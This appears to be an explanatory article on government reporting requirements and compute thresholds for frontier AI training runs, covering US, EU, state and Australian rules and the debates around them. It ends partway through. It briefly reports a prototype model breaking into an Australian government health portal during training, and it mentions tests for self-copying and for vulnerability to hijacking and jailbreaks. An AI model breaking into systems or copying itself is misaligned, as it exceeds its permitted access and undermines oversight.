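# Government visibility into large-scale AI training: reporting requirements and public standards for safety decisions

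## Why governments want to see large training runs, and what they can see now

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models, and governments learn about the work mostly from what those companies tell them. Since about 2021, researchers, officials and some developers have argued that governments should know more, and know it while a model is still in training. Some have also called for public standards, meaning published rules for deciding when a developer should stop training a model, release it or withdraw it. As of early December 2026, several US states and the European Union have binding rules on some of these matters, while the US federal government relies on voluntary ones.

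### How a frontier model comes about

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how a program turns an input, such as a question, into an output. To set the weights, the developer begins with pre-training, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text, code and images. The model predicts the next fragment of each passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with what follows and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer then makes the model useful by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The term "training run" covers all of this computation, from the first large-scale pre-training to the last round of reinforcement learning.

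Engineers state the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The total follows from the hardware and the time:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A training run on 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, uses about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips achieve 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Lawmakers use such totals as compute thresholds, above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. They also use them to help define a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, though each law defines the term differently.

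Training is also the stage with the largest physical footprint. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone may download, take up around one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A government that first learns of a model after training therefore has to deal with a file that people can copy and run on far less hardware than it took to train.

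During pre-training, an outsider may see a data centre and its power lines. The developer knows that a training run is under way, how large it will be and what abilities the company expects from it. A cloud company that rents out the chips may know some of this.

Later in training, the important facts are test results. Developers check whether a model can find software flaws, help with biological weapons or act against instructions. Most follow a safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities they test for, what safeguards each one requires and who decides. Frontier companies do much of this testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They are also the first to know when something goes wrong, and sometimes nobody else knows for months. The Straits Times reported in *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) that a prototype OpenAI model broke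 into an Australian government health portal during training in June 2026, and that the company did not alert the government until September.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, for instance to write code or run research, whether or not the model is later released. It can begin before the public has heard of the model, so outsiders may not know that it exists, let alone how well the company guards its weights. Security matters a great deal at this stage because a thief who copies the weights has the model.

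Release opens a model to outside scrutiny, often gradually. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because it could expose weaknesses in computer systems, as Geo News reported in *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). A limited group of organisations had access from April, and Anthropic expanded the group from roughly 50 to 200 in June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. When developers release a model, they usually publish a model report, or system card, on its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Customers and academics can then run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sometimes test models before release, by agreement with the developer. Even after release, only the developer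 sees most usage records. It is also usually the first to learn of a critical safety incident, meaning an event that a law requires it to report, such as theft of weights, loss of control of a model or serious harm.

### The demand in 2021 and 2023

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic made an early and detailed case for government monitoring, though they asked for much less than a view into training runs. They argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials lacked detailed and timely information. Their examples were problems of the time, such as facial recognition and manipulated video. They observed that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but that for AI, governments convened experts now and then, which was slow. They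 proposed that governments build permanent capacity for measurement (gathering information that reduces uncertainty) and monitoring (repeating the measurement to detect changes).

Most of what they wanted governments to watch was already public: the performance of products on the market, scores on standard tests, and the flow of research papers. One item on the list, the use of computing power, is relevant to training runs. For some systems, including language models, the computing power used in development directly affects the good or harm they can do later. A government that tracked where large amounts of computing power were in use might learn early who was likely to build highly capable systems.

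However, Whittlestone and Clark wrote in a footnote that governments would look only at what was commercially available and would not seek "privileged access" to corporate information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. Governments would get figures for computation from published papers. A government that kept to these limits would learn little about a model still in training, and its estimates would be reliable only as long as developers kept publishing. By early 2023 OpenAI was already publishing little about its models, which drew criticism from scientists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*.

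In their 2021 paper, Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring, and private money would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. The gap in knowledge would widen until some deployment caught policymakers off guard and led to hurried, poorly informed lawmaking. Events in Washington in 2026 partly fit this last prediction. After the news about Mythos, the White House prepared an order on frontier models, called off the signing in late May under pressure from technology figures, and signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The model's capabilities caught officials off guard, but Anthropic had itself disclosed the model and held it back, so this was not the unannounced deployment that Whittlestone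 and Clark had feared.

OpenAI went beyond the 2021 limit in February 2023 with *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, decide that a model is safe to release, or pull a model from use. It separately asked for major world governments to have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". Customers don't have this insight, because the existence and size of a run in progress are inside information.

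OpenAI also said that developers should submit to independent audits before releasing a system. At some point, it said, they might need independent review before starting to train a new system, and the most advanced developers might have to agree to limit how fast the computation used to create new models grows. OpenAI did not say how large a training run should be before governments have insight into it, what that insight should consist of, or who should write or enforce the standards. Lawmakers have since had to settle those questions.

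OpenAI later shifted its emphasis. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) still favoured accountability to public institutions and shared safety standards among the leading laboratories, and it proposed continued reporting on AI's impacts, but it did not repeat the earlier request about training runs. It held that most developers, and almost all uses of AI at its 2025 level, should face minimal additional regulation and certainly not a patchwork of 50 state regimes. For superintelligent systems, it expected ordinary regulation to achieve little and wanted close cooperation with national governments and their safety institutes instead.

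### Why the two requests are linked

Nobody can apply a standard without information. Suppose a rule requires a developer to stop training once a model passes a certain test of hacking skill. A regulator that does not know about the training run, or never receives the test result, cannot tell whether the developer complied. Information is also needed to decide whether to release a model, which depends on evidence about its safeguards, and whether to withdraw it, which depends on what it has done in use.

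The information a regulator needs depends on the form of the standard. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, so test results may be enough to apply it. A risk threshold is a level of likely harm above which an activity must not go ahead, so applying it also requires information about the safeguards, the users and the security of the weights. Developers may combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a given activity is acceptably safe in a given setting.

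Reporting requirements and public standards can exist without each other. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers to share safety test results with the government but set no rule on when a run had to end. Officials who receive results without such a rule can still warn other agencies, prepare defences or ask the legislature for new powers. The White House accord of September 2026 comes close to the reverse case. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how six companies signed up to internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard, the companies will meet regularly to work out standards, and the findings of their internal teams and outside auditors go to a committee of each company's own board. A company can hold itself to a good standard this way, but the public has to trust the company and its auditor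 that it does.

### Reasons for visibility and reasons for caution

The oldest argument for visibility is early warning. A large training run takes months, so a government that knows about one has time to prepare before the model reaches users. For example, it can repair software that the model will be able to attack. The US order of June 2026 is based largely on this argument.

Governments also want visibility so they can check what companies claim. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), lets developers design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to verify them. The title of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, sums up this approach. The report also describes an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed if they wait.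 Disclosure in the meantime gives them evidence for later laws.

Barnett goes further, arguing that a government that may one day want to slow or redirect AI development must be able to monitor training within its borders, and could lose the chance to build that ability if it waits. He concedes that comprehensive monitoring matters less to a government that will accept lower assurance, for instance by relying on legal liability or companies' self-reported results. How much a government needs to see therefore depends heavily on what it intends to do. Advance notice of a run and a summary of test results may be enough to prepare for a release, but would not be enough to verify that no one is training a forbidden model.

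The first reason for caution about reporting is that a report on a run in progress contains facts that competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to have. An office that collects such reports from every developer is therefore an attractive target. Companies may also fear that officials will use a candid report against them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the Australian plan, lists limits on the use of information in incident reports among the matters the government's announcement left open.

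Companies and the Trump administration object most openly to the cost of reporting. Writing a report is a small expense for a developer that runs ten thousand chips for months, but delays and differing requirements across several regulatory regimes could cost it much more.

Political misuse is harder to measure. Officials who know what each company is training, and who have some say over what happens next, could favour friends and punish critics. The June 2026 order lets the federal government help choose which partners get early access to certain models, but Mondaq points out that it contains no criteria for the choice. Anthropic, one of the companies most affected, has repeatedly clashed with the administration, according to Geo News. Together these facts make favouritism a practical concern, though neither is evidence of abuse. Narrow reports, secure storage and written criteria would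 reduce the risks of leaks and favouritism but not eliminate them.

### The regimes in December 2026

What a government can see now depends on its jurisdiction. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the US federal government a right to certain reports, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes. Its replacement, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on cooperation. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the voluntary framework under the new order was final but gave no details of its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

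Several states have passed laws that go further. In November 2026, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, described these laws and their dates and added that the federal bills with mandatory requirements had yet to pass. Congress may return to those bills in 2027, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

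The EU has had binding law on AI since 2024. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, applies the law to frontier developers, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out ways for them to comply. Australia has announced a plan but no draft legislation. A parliamentary committee has since issued 46 recommendations, which do not themselves change the law (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

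| Regime | Jurisdiction | Binding or voluntary | Who receives the information | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | United States (federal) | Binding reporting duties while in force | Federal government | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| AI Act | European Union | Binding | AI Office | In force since 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
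| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Union | Voluntary | AI Office | Published July 2025 |
| SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | California | Binding | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Binding | The public; state authorities | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Binding | Independent auditors, among others | Enacted; annual audits begin in 2028 |
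| Executive Order 14409 | United States (federal) | Voluntary for developers | Federal agencies, including the National Security Agency | Signed 2 June 2026; framework final by 3 August 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | United States (six companies) | Voluntary | A committee of each company's board | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Australian AI Standards | Australia | Binding, if enacted | A proposed new regulator and the government | Announced 10 November 2026; no draft law or start date |

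## Which training runs and developers are covered

Most of the binding rules apply only above a threshold, which lawmakers usually set as an amount of training computation. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set theirs at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher, and reserve the heavier duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Two ways to count a training run

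One method starts from the model. Text enters a language model as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. This gives a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's.

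Some newer models use only a small subset of their parameters for each token, and only that subset counts in the formula. Reinforcement learning also departs from the formula, because the model generates many attempts before it learns from them, and each generated token requires roughly two operations per parameter.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the speed each achieves and the training time. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second at 40% of its top speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which is some 29,000 chips for 100 days or 200,000 chips for about two weeks. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a compute threshold how long it has to react, because a developer with a larger cluster can cross the threshold sooner.

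A developer can use the first method before training starts, because it has already chosen the model's size and the amount of data. A cloud company can use the second method from its own records without knowing anything about the model, which makes it useful for checking a developer's figure.

There was no standard way to measure training computation when Heim and Koessler wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They thought the details mattered little because the computation used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% disagreement over a total amounts to less than two months of growth. But it can still decide whether the law applies to a developer just below a threshold.

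### The triggers in the legal texts

President Biden's 2023 order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose models, so the general threshold would have missed them. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the lower threshold made sense. They wrote that data quality matters much more for such tools, and that a threshold low enough to catch them might cover many laboratories.

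The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to this class, but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that one criterion is a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users.

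California's SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a foundation model (a general-purpose model with broad training data) using more than 10^26 operations, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much, so the law can apply from the first day of a run. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A small laboratory inside a large technology group can therefore qualify as large, but an independent start-up with little revenue does not, even if it has raised billions.

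According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, lawmakers responded to opposition by raising the revenue figure from $100 million, excluding models below the compute threshold from the bill, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

New York now uses the same formula, though its RAISE Act began with a different one. The act originally applied to models above 10^26 operations whose computation cost more than $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) that replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align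 More Closely with California*). The amending bill, published on the New York State Senate's website, keeps 10^26 as the definition of a frontier model and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with requirements similar to California's, according to The Paypers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP.

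Anthropic proposed a different combination in its June 2026 framework and has since turned it into a draft federal bill. The rules would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that California's revenue test leaves in the lower tier.

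| Rule | Computation | Test of the developer | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Operations used to train the model, without further detail |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable) | None | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | None | Separate line of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model |
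| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Same as California |
| Anthropic's framework | "Very large" models | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Not applicable |

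The last column matters more now than when the first of these rules appeared. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting each time would be burdensome. Yet Heim and Koessler acknowledged that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. The state laws count this later work, so they better suit a period in which developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

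A recital in the EU Act, which guides the Act's interpretation, counts the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model) toward a model's total. The California and New York laws do not mention synthetic data. A developer could use a great deal of computation to generate training data with one model and argue that none of that computation counts toward the next model's total.

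The rules also differ on companies that modify someone else's model. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model is itself treated as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the 10^26 operations, so on a plain reading the law does not cover a company that lightly adapts a downloaded model.

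### The case for computation, and Hooker's objections

Heim and Koessler begin their case with scaling laws, the observed patterns in which a model's prediction error falls as training computation rises. Lower error tends to bring greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm through misuse or failure. Because these relationships are all loose, Heim and Koessler call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk and defend it mainly on practical grounds.

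The main practical advantage of a computation threshold is that it can apply before the model exists, because a company about to rent or occupy tens of thousands of chips works out the total computation beforehand for its own budget. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts computation while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it might adjust a test score without giving up much capability. A cloud provider can verify the total without seeing the model's design or data.

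Training runs that use more computation also cost more, so a compute threshold tends to exclude universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in chip rental and 10^25 about $7 million, assuming an optimistic $1.80 an hour for an H100. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the same hourly rate gives about $125 million for the larger run. The computation a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed compute threshold reaches smaller firms each year. A fixed cost threshold instead covers fewer large runs as prices fall. A run of 10^26 operations that cost $125 million in one year would cost about $62 million two years later and fall below SB 1047's cost threshold, although the model would be no less capable.

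They therefore concluded that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. It should identify models that warrant government notification and closer scrutiny, and tests of each model should then determine what safeguards it needs. They compared this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before undertaking a full ecological risk assessment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute thresholds should not be used to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

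Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She concluded that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and noted that no model in use at the time met the one in the US order. In her view, the order's drafters overlooked the harms of existing systems and focused on dangers they merely expected from larger ones.

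Much of the dispute is about what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised relevant problems but misdescribed the rules, which mostly used computation to trigger reports and tests. They also thought the category in the US order was intentionally empty, because the abilities of models larger than any yet built are the hardest to foresee. Hooker's objection to computation as a measure of danger does not refute its use as a filter, but a filter also fails if dangerous models fall below the threshold. Hooker expected the link between computation and risk to shift rapidly, while Heim and Koessler expected it to change gradually and thought it unlikely that better techniques after pre-training would let a model skip several generations of scaling.

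### Developments since 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation used to train leading models, found in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI appears to have obtained the better model by putting more effort into post-training on a smaller base model. The finding is an estimate because OpenAI did not publish the totals. If it is right, a reporting threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger GPT-5.

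OpenAI's status as a large developer would not by itself bring its smaller models under the state laws. The duties in SB 53 concern a company's frontier models, and the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller ones. If a company reaches a new level of capability with a model trained on fewer than 10^26 operations, it may have no obligations to the state for that model, even if the law fully applies to an older, less capable one.

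Computation at run time creates a separate gap in coverage. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and an operator can have a model produce many answers and keep the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current thresholds do not count either method, because both improve results without adding to the training total. The same weights can be more or less dangerous depending on how much the user spends on running them.

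Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", further weakens compute thresholds. The student may be nearly as capable as the teacher even though its training stays below 10^25 FLOP, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Fenwick adds that distillation may not help a developer avoid regulation in the EU, where the authorities can also classify a model by its capabilities. California and New York have no such provision.

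Better algorithms have the same effect more slowly. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.3 × 10^25 three years later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell outside California's threshold in October 2025. CAISI's tests indicated that these models were far more vulnerable than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking, which makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and jailbreaking, which gets it past its safety rules. Those tests measured safeguards, and the amount of computation used in training does not predict how strong a model's safeguards are.

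On balance, these developments support Hooker's account of how unstable the link would be. They weaken the narrower proposal for a first filter less, because every route around a threshold depends to some extent on large training runs. Distillation needs a teacher model, and GPT-5 came from a company that had just trained a larger one. A filter can still identify which companies to watch, but it has become a poor way to decide which of their models to ask about.

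### How many models lie above each line

A threshold can also fail by catching too many models. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only a handful of models appeared to exceed 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 and 2 exceeded 10^26. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but expected other major laboratories to cross that threshold soon.

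Kumar and Manning project a median of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Their median for models above 10^26 FLOP is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. If these medians are right, more than twice as many models will exceed California's threshold by then as exceeded the EU's in April 2025.

They began with the total computation available for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided this share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training computation.

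The projection is probably more reliable for the direction of the trend than for the number of models. Its data end before reasoning models became common, and the paper acknowledges that its weighting of the two growth rates is subjective. Its list of notable models omits many smaller ones, which lowers the estimates. The count of models also differs from the number a law covers. For instance, a model available only in China would not fall under EU rules, while a company that modifies an existing model might.

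Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would take in a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a number regulators could plan for. But a developer could not be sure whether it was covered without knowing the size of its rivals' largest runs, which companies tend to keep secret. A model would also drop out of the rule, without having become any safer, when another developer trained a bigger one.

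Heim and Koessler think the EU AI Act implies a threshold that changes over time, because it defines the models it covers by comparison with the most advanced ones. They also warn that it is unclear whether a threshold should go up or down. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Growing evidence that models of a certain size are harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would many small firms starting to exceed it.

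### Regulating the company, or testing the model

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on entity-based regulation, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should regulate the company rather than the model. Many of the risks arise from how a developer works as a whole, such as how it guards its weights and uses unreleased models in its own research. A trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development would cover all of these practices. It would also still cover a company that obtains its best model from a smaller training run, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.

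It is hard to find a property of companies that identifies the right ones to cover. Bommasani and colleagues warn against the usual measures of size, such as headcount. Small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did, and some leading AI developers have few employees by the standards of other industries. A general measure of size may also cover a large bank or retailer that is only experimenting with AI. California's test counts all revenue of the developer and its affiliates, but it also requires a training run of 10^26 operations, which excludes such a bank. Research spending and AI revenue, which Anthropic's framework uses, fit the industry better, but a company has some freedom in deciding which salaries and chips count as AI research.

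Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. A test of hacking skill, for example, is a better guide to hacking risk than the number of operations in training, and the US order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark of this kind. However, full results come only after training. A developer can test unfinished versions during training, but by then it already holds weights that may be worth stealing. A rule that first applies at that point cannot govern how the company had secured the run or chosen its data up to then. There is also little agreement on which tests to trust.

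The number of users becomes known even later. It is a sensible trigger for risks that grow with use, but it would miss any model that is never released outside the company.

### The California report's conclusions

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training (including computation), the model's test results and its impact in use. They recommend that policymakers choose a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. For example, an exemption to protect start-ups can be based on headcount or revenue, while a rule against misuse should be based on what the model can do.

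They also propose three practical tests for any measure: when its value becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. An earlier AI rule in New York illustrates the need for outside checks. It let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and noncompliance was widespread. The total compute used in training at least leaves traces in a cloud provider's records, but someone needs access to those records to check it.

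The report's view on computation is close to Heim and Koessler's. Regulators should not use it alone, and if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply. The report finds thresholds based on risk tests and observed impact promising for safety policy but not yet practical. It also recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the measure as well as the threshold number, since changing the number would not help if the measure had stopped tracking risk.

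SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It pairs computation with revenue but has no counterpart to the EU's power to designate a model on other grounds. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Any change needs a new act of the Legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, still listed which companies to cover among the choices open to California in implementing the law.

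## What developers would report before and during training

The most detailed reporting scheme drafted for training runs is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 under President Biden's executive order, but it never took effect. The EU now requires early notice of a large model and, through its Code of Practice, much fuller documents by the time of release. California mainly requires developers to publish information, most of it when they release a model.

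### The draft US rule

The department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and surveys industries that matter to national defence. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) covered US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the country. Any of them would have had to notify BIS if they were conducting a training run above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations or planning one within six months. Owners of large computing clusters would have had a similar duty.

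Companies would have to email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October to identify the runs they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send the company questions, which it would have 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company that stopped doing large runs would still have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

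The questions had to address four subjects, and BIS could add more:

- current and planned training, including the physical and cyber security of the training process;
- who owns and who holds the model's weights, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful or unwanted behaviour out of a model, and what the company did in response;
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security.

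BIS was especially interested in tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, influence events, copy itself, or help people without state backing make biological weapons. But the draft did not require companies to run any of these tests, so a developer that ran few of them would have had few results to report. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that even while Biden's order was in force, companies never had to perform specific evaluations or report particular capabilities.

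The fixed calendar also left a gap. A company that decided on 16 April to begin a large run at once would not have to report it until 15 July, by which time a large cluster could have finished the run. In its comment on the draft, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI (2024)) proposed that companies report such unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week. It noted that this would also remove an incentive to start risky runs just after filing a report. MIRI also wanted BIS to adjust the interval between reports to the typical length of a large run. In its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry (2024)), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked for a one-week deadline for reporting dangerous abilities that a company had not foreseen.

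### The pilot survey and the comments

BIS had already tried out the questions in a mandatory survey, issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning the models in question. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at a Stanford event, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The law firm Wilson Sonsini reported that major developers and providers of computing power had sent in their first answers by September. Under the draft rule, those companies would have had to report only changes since then.

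Holmes (2024) filed a freedom of information request, *AI disclosures*, for whatever Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had submitted, but the statute behind the survey bars publication of the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Judging by industry comments, the survey apparently covered the conditions for stopping work as well as facts about models. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked BIS in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment and more on whether it had the right safeguards. It also said that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for deployment, and that the survey's performance benchmarks would need updating.

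Most of the industry's objections concerned the workload. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and said the estimate was too low, because the reports would need input from the teams that manage computing infrastructure, build models, run red-team tests, forecast customer demand and give legal advice. The Chamber wanted annual reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) would have accepted reports every six months, with 60 days to answer questions and a simple confirmation where nothing had changed.

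Even if BIS had underestimated the work tenfold, each company would have spent about 3,300 hours a year on it, less than two full-time jobs. At $200 an hour, that is about $670,000, or around 0.5% of the roughly $125 million that a run of 10^26 operations costs in chip rental. The hours alone are therefore a weak argument against quarterly reports from companies of this size. Annual reports would also have needed a longer planning horizon, since a yearly notice covering only the next six months would leave out the other half of the year. MIRI considered any interval longer than six months insufficient.

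BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The text of the later voluntary framework was still not public in August 2026, when the non-profit group Protect Democracy requested a copy from BIS in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026).

### What the EU receives

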